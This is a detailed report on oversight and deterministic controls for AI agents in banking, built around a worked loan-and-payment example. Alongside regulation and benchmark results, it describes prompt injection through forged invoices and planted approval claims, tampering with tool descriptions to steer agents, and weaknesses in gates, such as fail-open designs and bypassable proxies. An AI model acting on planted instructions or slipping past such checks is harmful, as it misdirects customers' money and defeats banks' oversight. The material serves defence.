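The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has taken a similar risk-based approach. Its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposed limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The final practices of October 2026 also use risk-based criteria for human approval.

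The FSB's decisions have no legal force, but Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* warned at the consultation stage that supervisors may eventually use the practices to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations. A firm that ignores the threshold for human approval might then have to explain how else it prevents large mistaken payments.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority published a good-practice paper on 19 October 2026. The paper isn't binding either. Binding duties come from other sources, such as the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for their parts of a firm. They can face personal sanctions if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. An executive in charge of payments would therefore need to know how the agent's controls work, but wouldn't need to approve its payments.

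UK data protection law comes closer to giving people a right to a human decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave firms more freedom to make significant decisions about individuals by automated means alone, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A firm that does so must inform the person, let them make their case, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision counts as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a signature from someone who didn't consider the case wouldn't exempt the firm from these duties.

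### When EU law gives a borrower the right to a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from a stricter rule. Article 22 gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Article 22 allows a firm to automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A lender that relies on either exception therefore needs staff who can reconsider the result.

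In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered what happens when a machine produces the score and an officer makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative assessment of a woman who then failed to get a loan. She asked the agency how it had calculated her score, and it refused to reveal the details, calling them a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

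The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection. The lender could say it hadn't calculated the score, and the agency could say it hadn't refused the loan.

This is a problem for a bank that adds a human approver only to stay outside Article 22. If a low score almost always leads to refusal, the officer's signature may not change the legal position. European data protection authorities take a similar view in their guidelines on automated decisions, under which human involvement must be more than token and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court considered a score that one company passed to another. It is less certain how far its reasoning extends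 to a score that one tool passes to another inside the same bank.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, is more specific about consumer loans. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes an explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. These rights apply even if the processing is only partly automated. But they arise only when the consumer asks, so the lender doesn't have to have a person check every automated step beforehand.

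The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the system itself. It classes AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except systems that detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

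Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each credit score. It does have such a rule for certain biometric systems, where generally no one may act on an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

The oversight duty doesn't apply to credit scoring yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR.

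Both laws protect individuals, so they would generally not cover a score of Alder Woodworks as a company. But if the agent mistakenly ran the consumer score on Reyes, it would be evaluating an individual's creditworthiness, and rules that the bank's lawyers had assumed were irrelevant to the business loan could apply.

### A rule that requires automated checks

Stock trading offers a precedent for controls on software that acts faster than people can review its actions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that give their customers such access. Before then, some customers could use a broker's connection to the market without passing through the broker's checks.

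The rule requires controls that act before an order reaches the market. They must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and reject orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, or because they look like duplicates. They must also restrict access to approved people and accounts. The broker has to keep direct and exclusive control over most of these checks, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year. People set the limits and are responsible for them, but nobody has to approve individual orders.

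On 1 August 2012, a failure of such controls proved expensive for the broker Knight Capital. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm traces the error to a software update to the system that split customers' orders and sent them to the market. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. The update reused a setting that had once activated an old trading function, which was still on the eighth server. When orders arrived there, the old function kept sending new orders to the market even after the original ones had been filled.

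The system received 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it sent out millions of orders and made over 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, in the first enforcement case under the rule.

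Knight had several controls, but they were in the wrong place or did nothing. It checked many orders before they entered the system, but didn't compare the orders leaving with those that had come in. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

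Staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. A second person could have helped earlier by checking that the update had reached all eight servers, but Knight had no written procedure requiring this check.

The case supports placing a gate immediately before the tools, so that no software can change an action after the check. A payment agent would also need a limit on its total spending. Corbin's 250,000 dollars might be under the limit for a single payment, but forty copies would cost the bank 10 million. The analogy is limited because exchanges trade standard products, and an order's price and size are easy to check, whereas an automated order limit can't determine whether a furniture company deserves a loan.

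The EU has similar rules for algorithmic trading, including limits on order prices and sizes and a function that cancels all outstanding orders. It also generally requires banks to run an automated check before a customer authorises a euro transfer, comparing the payee's name with the account number and warning of any mismatch. This could expose a forged invoice that names Corbin but lists a fraudster's account. But the customer can ignore the warning, and the check won't help if the fraudster's account is in a matching name.

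### Which actions need a person?

Applied to particular actions, the binding rules look like this:

| Action | Must a person approve it? | Does the law require an automated check? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a consumer loan in the US | No, but the lender must provide specific reasons | No |
| Refuse a consumer loan in the EU | A person must review it if the borrower asks; a solely automated refusal is lawful only under an exception | No |
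| Score an individual's creditworthiness in the EU, from December 2027 | No, but trained people must oversee the system | The system must log events automatically |
| Lend to a US bank's own director above a set amount | Yes, a majority of the board | No |
| Lend to an ordinary company such as Alder | Generally no | Generally no |
| Pay the company's supplier | Generally no, though European rules require customers to authenticate many of their own payments | In the EU, a name check for many euro transfers |
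| Send an order to a US stock exchange | No | Yes, before the order reaches the market |

Whether to require the credit officer's approval for Alder's loan is therefore mostly up to the bank. It could require approval for every loan or only for those above a certain size, or it could let the agent pay routine invoices within a daily limit. Whichever it chooses, it remains liable for paying a sanctioned supplier or giving a false reason for refusing credit. Guidance from the OCC and the FSB gives the bank grounds to require human approval for large payments that it can't reverse. The same guidance leaves room for automated controls on frequent, small and easily corrected actions, provided the bank can show that the controls work.

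## How can the choice among approved tools be checked?

In the Alder loan, the agent has permission to run both credit scores, because the bank makes personal loans as well as business loans. If it mistakenly runs the consumer score on Dana Reyes, the call passes a permission check. It also passes a format check, because her name and date of birth are valid inputs for the tool. To catch the error, code has to compare the borrower in this case with the type of borrower each score is for.

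### How often do agents choose the wrong tool?

Financial benchmarks from 2026 give very different error rates, partly because they count errors differently. In *FinToolBench*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tagged 760 financial tools by how current their data is, whether they inform, advise or transact, and which regulatory domain they belong to. They gave four models 295 questions that required tools. Among the questions where a model called a tool, 12 to 18% involved a tool from the wrong domain, such as a stock-market tool for a cryptocurrency question. This kind of error is probably the closest match to the Alder error. In 33 to 46%, the data wasn't current enough, and in 50 to 72%, the type of tool didn't fit the user's intent. These rates are rough because language models assigned the tags and judged the matches. The tested models are also old or small by current standards.

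GPT-4o had the lowest rate of domain errors, but it called a tool for only 23% of the questions. A check on the choice of tool can't detect a missing call. Soni (2026) warns in *ToolFailBench* that overall accuracy scores can hide this problem, because a model that skips a necessary tool may score the same as one that calls it and ignores the result.

*FinMCP-Bench* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool calls of six models with expert-checked reference answers, using 65 tools from an investment app. The models matched the reference exactly for 15 to 66% of requests that needed one tool, and for at most 10.6% of single requests that needed several. The test is strict because one unnecessary call counts as a failure. The model with the most exact matches overall found the right tool for 83% of the one-tool requests, but 44% of the tools it called weren't in the reference.

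Stronger models choose tools better. In *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has 800 tasks and 247 tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.896 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary tools. The next three models in the overall ranking scored about 0.80. The reference answers began as attempts by three of the tested models, which may have raised those models' scores. All 13 models were weaker at using what the tools returned, and the best score for this was 3.23 out of 5.

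These three benchmarks mostly use tools for market and company data, so they don't show how often an agent would pick the wrong credit score. But even their best results would mean many errors at a bank that handles thousands of loans.

### What sways the choice

A model normally can't see a tool's code, so it chooses based on the tool's name, its description and the parameters it accepts. Small differences in these can greatly affect its choice. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing. When one description also included a claim that the tool was the most effective and an instruction to call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used that tool over seven times as often as the other. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool on the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

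*BiasBusters* (2025) also found that descriptions were the main cue when models chose among equivalent tools. However, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found that parameters had larger effects. They changed one feature at a time and tested five newer models. When they renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", the models chose the changed tool over the original only 1 to 10% of the time. Renaming the field "receiver" had little effect. The models may have avoided "recipient_id" because they took it to mean an internal identifier, when the user had given an email address.

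Every tool in these comparisons could do the job, so Li and colleagues measured preferences, not errors. When they tested requests to copy in another recipient, which only one tool could do, all five models chose that tool even when it came second. This suggests that a bank should make the differences between its tools explicit, for example by requiring a company registration number for the small-business score. But the file also contains Reyes's date of birth, so the consumer score would still look usable.

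### A registry with conditions of use

A tool registry is the bank's list of approved tools. If it lists only names, it can't help choose between two approved scores. Each entry also needs conditions of use that code can read. The table shows invented entries for the two scores next to the facts of Alder's application.

| Field | Consumer score | Small-business score | Alder's application |
|---|---|---|---|
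| Purpose | Personal loans | Business loans | Business loan for equipment |
| Validated for | Individuals who borrow for themselves | Companies with revenue below 10 million dollars and at least two years of accounts | Company with revenue of 2 million dollars and eight years of accounts |
| Required inputs | Date of birth, personal credit file | Registration number, latest accounts | All available |
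| Version | 3.2 | 2.0 | |
| Approval expires | 30 June 2027 | 31 March 2027 | Dated 12 January 2027 |
| Owner | Consumer credit team | Business lending team | |

When the agent asks to run the consumer score on Reyes, the gate proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the case number from the session and retrieves the application from the bank's loan system. It doesn't rely on the agent's description of the case.
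2. It retrieves the registry entry for the exact version that would run, and confirms that the approval hasn't expired.
3. It compares the purpose. The entry covers personal loans and the application is for a business loan, so the comparison fails.
4. It compares the borrower with the validated population. Alder is a company and the score is for individuals, so this fails as well.
5. It refuses the call, returns the two reasons to the agent and names the small-business score as the tool whose conditions fit. It also logs the decision.

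In step 4, the gate has to look up who the borrower is. If it compared the validated population only with the person named in the call, the check would pass, because Reyes is an individual.

Sometimes the agent would be right to request Reyes's consumer score. If she personally guarantees the loan, the bank may want to know whether she could repay it. The registry could allow this with a separate purpose, "assess a guarantor", which applies only if the application includes a guarantee. But the agent might then use her score to price Alder's loan. To prevent this, the pricing model's registry entry should list the applicant's small-business score as a required input.

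The gate also needs a rule for missing facts. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes written contracts for agents, with fields for version, owner, exclusions, required evidence and how recent that evidence must be. Song distinguishes between lookups that succeed but find nothing, lookups that fail, and evidence that is outdated. If the loan system times out when the gate checks whether the borrower is a company, the gate should withhold the score until it has an answer, or escalate, rather than treat the timeout as a no. Song illustrates the method with worked examples but provides no evidence on how many errors such contracts prevent.

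A bank can't rely on suppliers to fill in these fields. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which has a public registry. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) took a random sample of servers and examined 2,766 tools from those that ran successfully. The tools' parameter definitions had no fatal errors, but 58.8% of the tools lacked the optional safety annotations, which can, for example, mark a tool as read-only. Even complete annotations wouldn't record which borrowers the bank validated a score for, because only the bank knows that.

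Some conditions are also hard to turn into fields. A validation report might warn that a score is unreliable for businesses whose income has recently changed in character. Someone has to decide what counts as a change in character, or send doubtful cases to a person.

### Offering only the tools that fit

The bank can make the same comparison before the agent chooses. At the scoring step for Alder, code would filter the registry and offer the agent only the small-business score. The names, descriptions and order of the other scores then couldn't influence the choice. IMDA suggests the related measure of splitting work among specialised agents so that each has only the tools for its own task.

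A shortlist based on tool descriptions may not exclude unsuitable tools. Lu and colleagues' baseline system gives the agent the 20 tools whose descriptions most resemble the question. This makes a large catalogue manageable, but tools for two different credit scores have very similar descriptions, so both would probably make the list. The system can also remove tools with incompatible tags before the agent chooses. In a separate test, adding the tags to the descriptions reduced mismatches, but the model also called tools less often. Removing an unsuitable tool is safer than warning the model about it, if the tags are right.

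If the facts the filter relies on are wrong, it may hide the correct tool, and the agent may use a worse one or continue without it. The gate should therefore escalate when no tool fits. It should also check each call again before running it, because the facts can change after the agent receives the list.

### Fixed routing

Where the facts determine the tool, the agent doesn't have to choose at all. The bank can give it a single tool called "score the applicant", which takes only a case number. Code behind that tool then picks the score:

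```
if the borrower is an individual and the loan is personal:
    run the consumer score
else if the borrower is a company within the validated range:
    run the small-business score
else:
    escalate
```

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested a similar design on 156 cases in a simulated retail bank, with four models that a bank could run on its own computers. In one version, code ran all the relevant lookups and the model decided what to do with the results. In another, the model chose its lookups one at a time. The models handled 90.5% of cases correctly with the fixed lookups and 88.8% when they chose their own.

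The difference is small, so the experiment gives little reason to expect fixed routing to make an agent much more accurate overall. The main benefit of fixed routing is that the bank knows in advance which tool will run and can test the routing rule directly. But the routing code will act on any error in its inputs. If an employee registers Alder's loan as a personal loan to Reyes, the code will run the consumer score every time.

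### Running a second tool or recomputing the result

Comparing results can reveal an error that the registry misses, as long as the second result is independent enough. If the bank has two scores validated for small companies, a large difference between them is a good reason to escalate. The consumer score would be a poor comparison for Alder because it covers Reyes, not her company. If the agent enters 25,000 dollars instead of 250,000 into two pricing models, the two prices may match and still be wrong. The second calculation should therefore take the amount directly from the signed application.

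Recomputing also helps when the agent chose the right tools. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 simulated banking tasks. They fully completed 34 to 55% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one task, a customer was due credits for two merchant returns, less $344.20 in processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agent subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again separately, a mistake all four models made.

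A registry would allow both posting a credit and charging a fee, because each action is appropriate here. To find the error, code has to work out the customer's total from the original records. In most of the faulty attempts, the customer received $14,597.89 instead of $14,942.09. A gate that kept a running total could have refused the extra fee.

Checking only the total isn't always enough. In another task, the agents had to divide 40,000 dollars among three partners. They paid out exactly 40,000 dollars every time, but in 15 of 32 attempts the individual shares were wrong. The code therefore has to recompute each partner's share.

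Banks should also have ordinary code count days instead of asking a model, since this is easy for code. In Huyut's simulated bank, customers could withdraw from certain credit agreements within 14 days. The models handled these cases correctly only 67 to 71% of the time across all five system designs, and fixed lookups helped little.

### Tampering with tool descriptions

If a tool's description can sway the model, someone who can edit the description can steer the model without changing the tool's code. A supplier might do this to win more business, and an attacker might do it to direct calls to a harmful tool. Filtering by the registry limits the damage, but only if the attacker can't edit the registry too.

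The bank's registry team can attach a digital signature to each entry it approves. The gate verifies the signature before using the entry and rejects any entry altered after signing. The signature doesn't show that the entry was correct when the team approved it. If the team mistakenly approved the consumer score for use on companies, the gate would still accept that entry.

Pinning a tool's version means the agent can use only the exact version the bank approved, including its description and parameters. An update has no effect until the bank approves it. This is harder for a tool that runs on a supplier's computers, because the supplier can change the code and leave the description and version number the same. In that case, the bank can run the tool itself or regularly send it test cases with known answers.

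Reviewers should look at every change to an entry, even those that seem cosmetic. The "recipient_id" result shows that renaming a single field can nearly stop models from choosing a tool. After such a change, the bank should rerun its tests of which tool the agent picks. IMDA recommends managing changes so that small ones don't have outsized effects. Song suggests recording the prompts, tools, knowledge and policies of each release together, so that a firm can restore the whole combination if an update causes problems.

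### If code can name the right tool, why use an agent?

This objection is correct for much of the Alder loan. The bank's policy requires the identity check and the sanctions screen, the type of borrower determines the score, and the payment follows the approval. Once the application is in the loan system, an ordinary program could run all seven tools in order. Huyut's results are consistent with this, since letting the models choose their own lookups didn't improve their decisions.

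But requests rarely arrive as completed forms. Cao and colleagues note that financial practitioners often ask implicit and underspecified questions. Reyes might send a supplier's quote and some accounts with a message saying she needs a new cutter before the spring orders. An agent can work out that she wants an equipment loan, find the relevant figures, and ask for whatever is missing.

Code can also often rule out a tool even when it can't identify the best one. Suppose Alder's accounts show a terrible year and the agent needs to find out why. It might look at the payment history, the order book or insurance records, and what it finds will affect where it looks next. No simple rule can determine the best next lookup, but code can still block a consumer score lookup or a payment at that point.

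| Part of the loan | Can code name the tool? | What the agent contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Usually not | Works out what Reyes wants and asks for missing documents |
| Identity and sanctions checks | Yes, from the policy | Finds other people or companies in the documents who may need checking |
| Credit score and pricing | Yes, from the borrower and loan type | Extracts figures from the accounts |
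| Explaining a bad year | Only in part | Chooses what to look up and which questions to ask |
| Approval and payment | Yes, from the policy | Drafts the request and follows up on delays |

Many firms already combine the two approaches. According to IMDA, most agent systems in businesses mix deterministic rules with some autonomy.

In such a system, the agent can still determine indirectly which tool runs. If it records the borrower on an application as "Dana Reyes, individual", the routing code will run the consumer score. The bank should therefore use its own records, where it can, for the facts that determine the choice of tool. For Alder, it could look up the registration number in the official company register, and have a person confirm the borrower's type if the register doesn't match the agent's entry.

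## How does a deterministic gate judge a tool call?

The payment at the end of Alder's loan needs its own check, because picking the right credit score doesn't protect it. The gate has to check the payee, the account and the amount against information that neither a fraudster nor a confused agent can alter.

A gate can be written as a small function. The one in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) takes three inputs: the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database. It returns "allow" or "reject" without changing any records or calling a language model. If it rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason as an error message so it can try something else.

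### No other route to the money

Every call must pass through the gate, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. Gong and colleagues apply this to finance by giving the agent no standing authority to move money. In practice, the software behind the gate holds the payment system's key, and the agent can only submit requests. An agent that writes its own code, or finds a second tool connected to the same payment system, still doesn't have the key.

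A gate can easily leave some tool calls unchecked. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools. A firm can add the proxy without changing the agent, but it can't check calls to tools that are built into the agent and bypass it.

The bank also has to decide what happens when the gate breaks. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* let the call through if they crash, so that a programming error doesn't block legitimate actions. That is reasonable in a simulated airline, but with payments, anyone who could crash the gate could make payments without being checked. Gong and colleagues instead require that nothing run if the control software can't verify the policy, the approval or the state of the account. Staff then switch to a manual procedure that the bank has already prepared.

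### Which facts count?

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a gate that keeps its own store of facts. These facts can come only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent's statements never enter the store. If planted text leads the agent to claim that the customer has approved a transfer, the gate looks for the approval in its store and doesn't find one.

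An email that the agent opens is also a tool result, so the gate has to distinguish structured fields from free text. The bank's own system fills in the account number in a transaction record, but an account number in the body of an invoice shows only that someone wrote it there.

Structured records can mislead too. Yu and colleagues warn that if a rule permits payments to anyone in the transaction history, an outsider who gets into that history would count as a known payee. They suggest that such rules also consider whether the earlier payment was incoming or outgoing, how recent it was, or whether the user has confirmed the payee. Their tests don't measure this weakness, because AgentDojo's attacks edit the text of existing records and can't create new ones.

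A customer's message is good evidence of what the customer wants, but weaker evidence of other facts. In one of the simulated airline tasks, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with gates that checked the booking record instead of the customer's message. Without gates, Reddy and colleagues counted at most one success in 16. Dana Reyes can reliably tell the bank that she wants Corbin Machinery paid, but she probably knows Corbin's account number only from Corbin's paperwork. If she copies the number from a forged invoice into her application, a gate that checks the account number only against the application will approve a payment to the fraudster.

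### Prohibitions and preconditions

A prohibition blocks a call while a stated condition is true. A precondition blocks a call until a stated condition is true. They can look like two ways to word the same rule. For example, a bank could write its sanctions rule for Corbin in either form:

- Prohibition: refuse the payment if Corbin's screening result is "match".
- Precondition: allow the payment only if Corbin's screening result is "no match".

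The two versions agree whenever a result exists. They differ if the agent forgot to screen Corbin.

| Corbin's screening result | Under the prohibition | Under the precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Blocks | Blocks |
| No match | Allows | Allows |
| No result on record | Allows | Blocks |

When no result is on record, a precondition that requires "no match" blocks the call, but a prohibition that applies only to a "match" does not. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for policy clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

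One of their own tests shows how a prohibition can fail silently. In a simulated workplace chat, a rule prohibited messages to unknown recipients, but it checked only for an argument called "recipient". Several tools stored the target under another name, so the rule missed prohibited messages sent through them. Of the 105 attacks in this test, 15 succeeded, all through tools that the rule was supposed to cover.

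Preconditions can also delay legitimate payments when a database is slow, and they don't suit every rule. Most loans have no fraud hold, and it would be impractical to record that for each one. A prohibition is the natural choice here, provided the gate doesn't treat a failed lookup as evidence that there is no hold.

### An account number that appears only in an invoice

Suppose Reyes's signed application names Corbin and the price of 250,000 dollars, but leaves the account number blank because she doesn't have it yet. An invoice then arrives by email, listing an account number ending in 9071. The bank has already screened everyone, and a credit officer has approved the loan and the supplier. The agent now requests a payment of 250,000 dollars to Corbin at that account.

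The bank's rules for this tool could look like this. An unmet requirement means refusal unless the rule states otherwise.

```
before supplier_payment(case, payee, account, amount):

    look up the application, fraud holds, screening results,
        approvals and call-back records for this case
    if any lookup fails: ESCALATE

    R1  REFUSE if the case has a fraud hold
    R2  REQUIRE the payee's screening result is "no match"
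    R3  REQUIRE the payee and amount match the application
    R4  REQUIRE approval from an officer whose limit covers the amount
    R5  REQUIRE the account is in the application,
            or in a call-back record for this payee;
            otherwise ESCALATE

    ALLOW
```

R1 is a prohibition and the other four rules are preconditions. The gate works through them in order.

| Rule | What the gate finds | Where it looks | Result |
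|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No fraud hold | Fraud system | Pass |
| R2 | "No match" for Corbin | Screening log | Pass |
| R3 | Corbin, 250,000 dollars | Signed application | Pass |
| R4 | Approval by an officer with a 500,000 dollar limit | Approval system | Pass |
| R5 | No account number in the application and no call-back record | Application, call-back log | Escalate |

The payment doesn't run. The agent receives a message that neither the customer nor the payee has confirmed the account, and the case goes to the bank's payments staff. If the agent added that the account number comes from an official invoice, the result would be the same, because none of the rules uses the agent's remarks.

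Suppose the invoice is genuine and lists Corbin's real account, ending 4410. The gate looks up the same records, finds the same gap and escalates again, which is a false refusal. Yu and colleagues found a similar one when they tested their gate on an AgentDojo task in which the customer asks the agent to pay a bill. The correct account number appears only in the bill, so the gate refused the legitimate payment along with the attacker's. They point out that tuning the rule cannot remove the problem, because the rule cannot distinguish a good number found in a document from a bad one.

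To supply the missing fact with a call-back, a member of the payments staff phones Corbin on a number from the bank's own records or another independent source, never the one printed on the invoice. The employee asks Corbin to read out its account number and records the answer with the date and the phone number used. If Corbin reads out the number ending 4410 and the invoice shows the same one, the agent can resubmit its request and R5 will pass. If the invoice is forged, Corbin will still give the number ending 4410, so the payment to 9071 stays blocked and the agent can submit a new one to the right account.

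The agent must not be able to write to the call-back log, or it could confirm the account itself. The call-back gives the bank a fact that none of its systems contained. The bank can reuse the record for later payments to Corbin, so the cost depends mainly on the number of new or changed accounts.

### Hand-written gates

A programmer can write rules like R1 to R5 directly from the policy. Reddy and colleagues wrote four such gates for the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The gates blocked cancellations that the policy didn't allow, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and edits to records that the agent hadn't read. The airline's tools accepted any well-formed request, and 78% of the agent's failures left the database in the wrong state without an error message.

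The gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Consistency improved more, with pass^5 rising from 8% to 26%.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 refusals were all correct. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were correct. The overall success rate does not show this difference. The researchers also tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they wrote them for, so the gates might do worse on new tasks.

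Blocking a bad call doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a good one. In one task, the agent kept repeating the forbidden request and never succeeded. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, extra gates brought no improvement. A bank should find out what its payment system already blocks before writing a gate that duplicates those checks.

### Rules for each tool and argument

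Progent uses a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as "allow a payment if the recipient is this account". Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow one, and the gate blocks any call that matches no rule.

Few firms could write such a list by hand for every request. Instead, a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary code then compares the old policy with the proposed one. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

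$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Any wider policy needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates were wider, so a person would have had few to review.

The weak point in Alder's case is the first draft of the policy. If Reyes asks the bank to pay Corbin and gives no account number, the model has no trusted number to put in the rule. It might leave the account unrestricted, and a payment to 9071 would then pass without any change to the policy. If the model leaves out the payment tool instead, adding the tool later requires approval, and the outcome depends on whether the approver checks the account.

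*AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for writing rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. In its financial example, the trigger is a transaction, the condition is an amount above a threshold, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The rule is easy to read and would hold the 250,000 dollar payment until someone confirmed it, but it does not check who owns the account. *AgentSpec*'s tests covered code execution, physical robots and self-driving cars, but not banking.

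### Tracking data from untrusted sources

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, labels data by its source and checks the labels before each tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's trusted request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. It doesn't see the contents of outside documents.
2. A separate model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts values such as an account number.
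3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the security policy to the tool, its arguments and their labels.

A sentence planted in Corbin's invoice can't add a payment to the plan, because the planning model never reads the invoice. The sentence can still change the account number that the other model extracts, but that number carries a label showing that it came from an untrusted source. One of the example rules in *CaMeLoT* forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from such a source. Labels also carry over to new values, so a total that the program calculates from the lines of an invoice counts as untrusted.

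This differs from R5, which compares the number with trusted records regardless of where the agent got it. Suppose the application and a genuine emailed invoice both contain the account ending 4410, and the agent copies it from the invoice. R5 allows the payment because the number is right. A strict rule on labels refuses it because the number came from an email. But labels can protect values that the bank can't check against a trusted record.

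Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole program before any tool runs. If a plan contains a payment but no approval step, the agent can find this out immediately instead of failing at the last step.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Yu and colleagues, who cite the original results in more detail, report that the share of tasks completed fell by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, and from 84% to 77% in the main configuration. A bank would have to test how well its own model can plan without seeing the documents.

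### An approved intent instead of a free request

In the design by Gong and colleagues, the agent fills in a structured proposal called a financial action intent. It lists the agent's identity, the person accountable for it, the mandate and policy version, the asset, amount and recipient, the payment route, and the sources of the information. Control software outside the agent checks the proposal and, if it passes, issues a signed token, which is a digital permit for that one action. The payment software accepts the proposal only if the token is authentic, hasn't expired, carries an unused one-time number, and matches a digital fingerprint of the proposal's exact contents. This makes the token a bound approval: if the account is changed after the check, the fingerprint changes too and the payment fails. The agent can attach its reasons for the payment, which may help staff diagnose errors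 later but don't affect the decision.

The design's test used 36 scripted attacks across four areas of finance. An agent with direct access to the payment software carried out all 36. When common checks ran in the same software as the agent, 20 attacks still got through, including repeated payments and payments whose recipient was changed after the check. With separate control software and tokens, none did. All three versions accepted the eight legitimate actions.

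The test involved no language model, and Gong and colleagues note that rates of exactly zero or one are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or absent. The result therefore shows that the prototype works as designed, but it doesn't show how often attacks on a real bank would succeed. The token also doesn't make the proposal correct. If the agent enters the account ending 9071 from the start and no rule checks where that account number came from, the token will protect a payment to the fraudster.

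### Results on simulated banking tasks

Yu and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same agent model. Their own gate used three rules: the agent could pay only accounts that the customer had named or that appeared in the transaction history, set only passwords the customer had supplied, and make only changes the customer had asked for.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | User's task completed during an attack |
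|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Mark outside text and tell the agent to ignore instructions in it | 36.5% | 77.1% | 66.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 31.9% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| Remove tools that the task doesn't seem to need | 11.8% | 58.3% | 49.7% |
| Progent, with automatic policies | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

The agent was a single open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. The results cover two runs of each of the 144 banking attack cases, 288 in total, and three runs of each of the 16 ordinary user tasks. With so few ordinary tasks, the gate's effect on them is uncertain. The estimate is a loss of 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The gate's lead over Progent on these tasks isn't statistically significant either.

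The result of zero successful attacks is more convincing because the agent tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of the 288 cases, and the gate refused it every time. The gate also refused every such call in a further 144 cases where the planted text also claimed that the customer had approved the change. Without the gate, 34.7% of those attacks succeeded.

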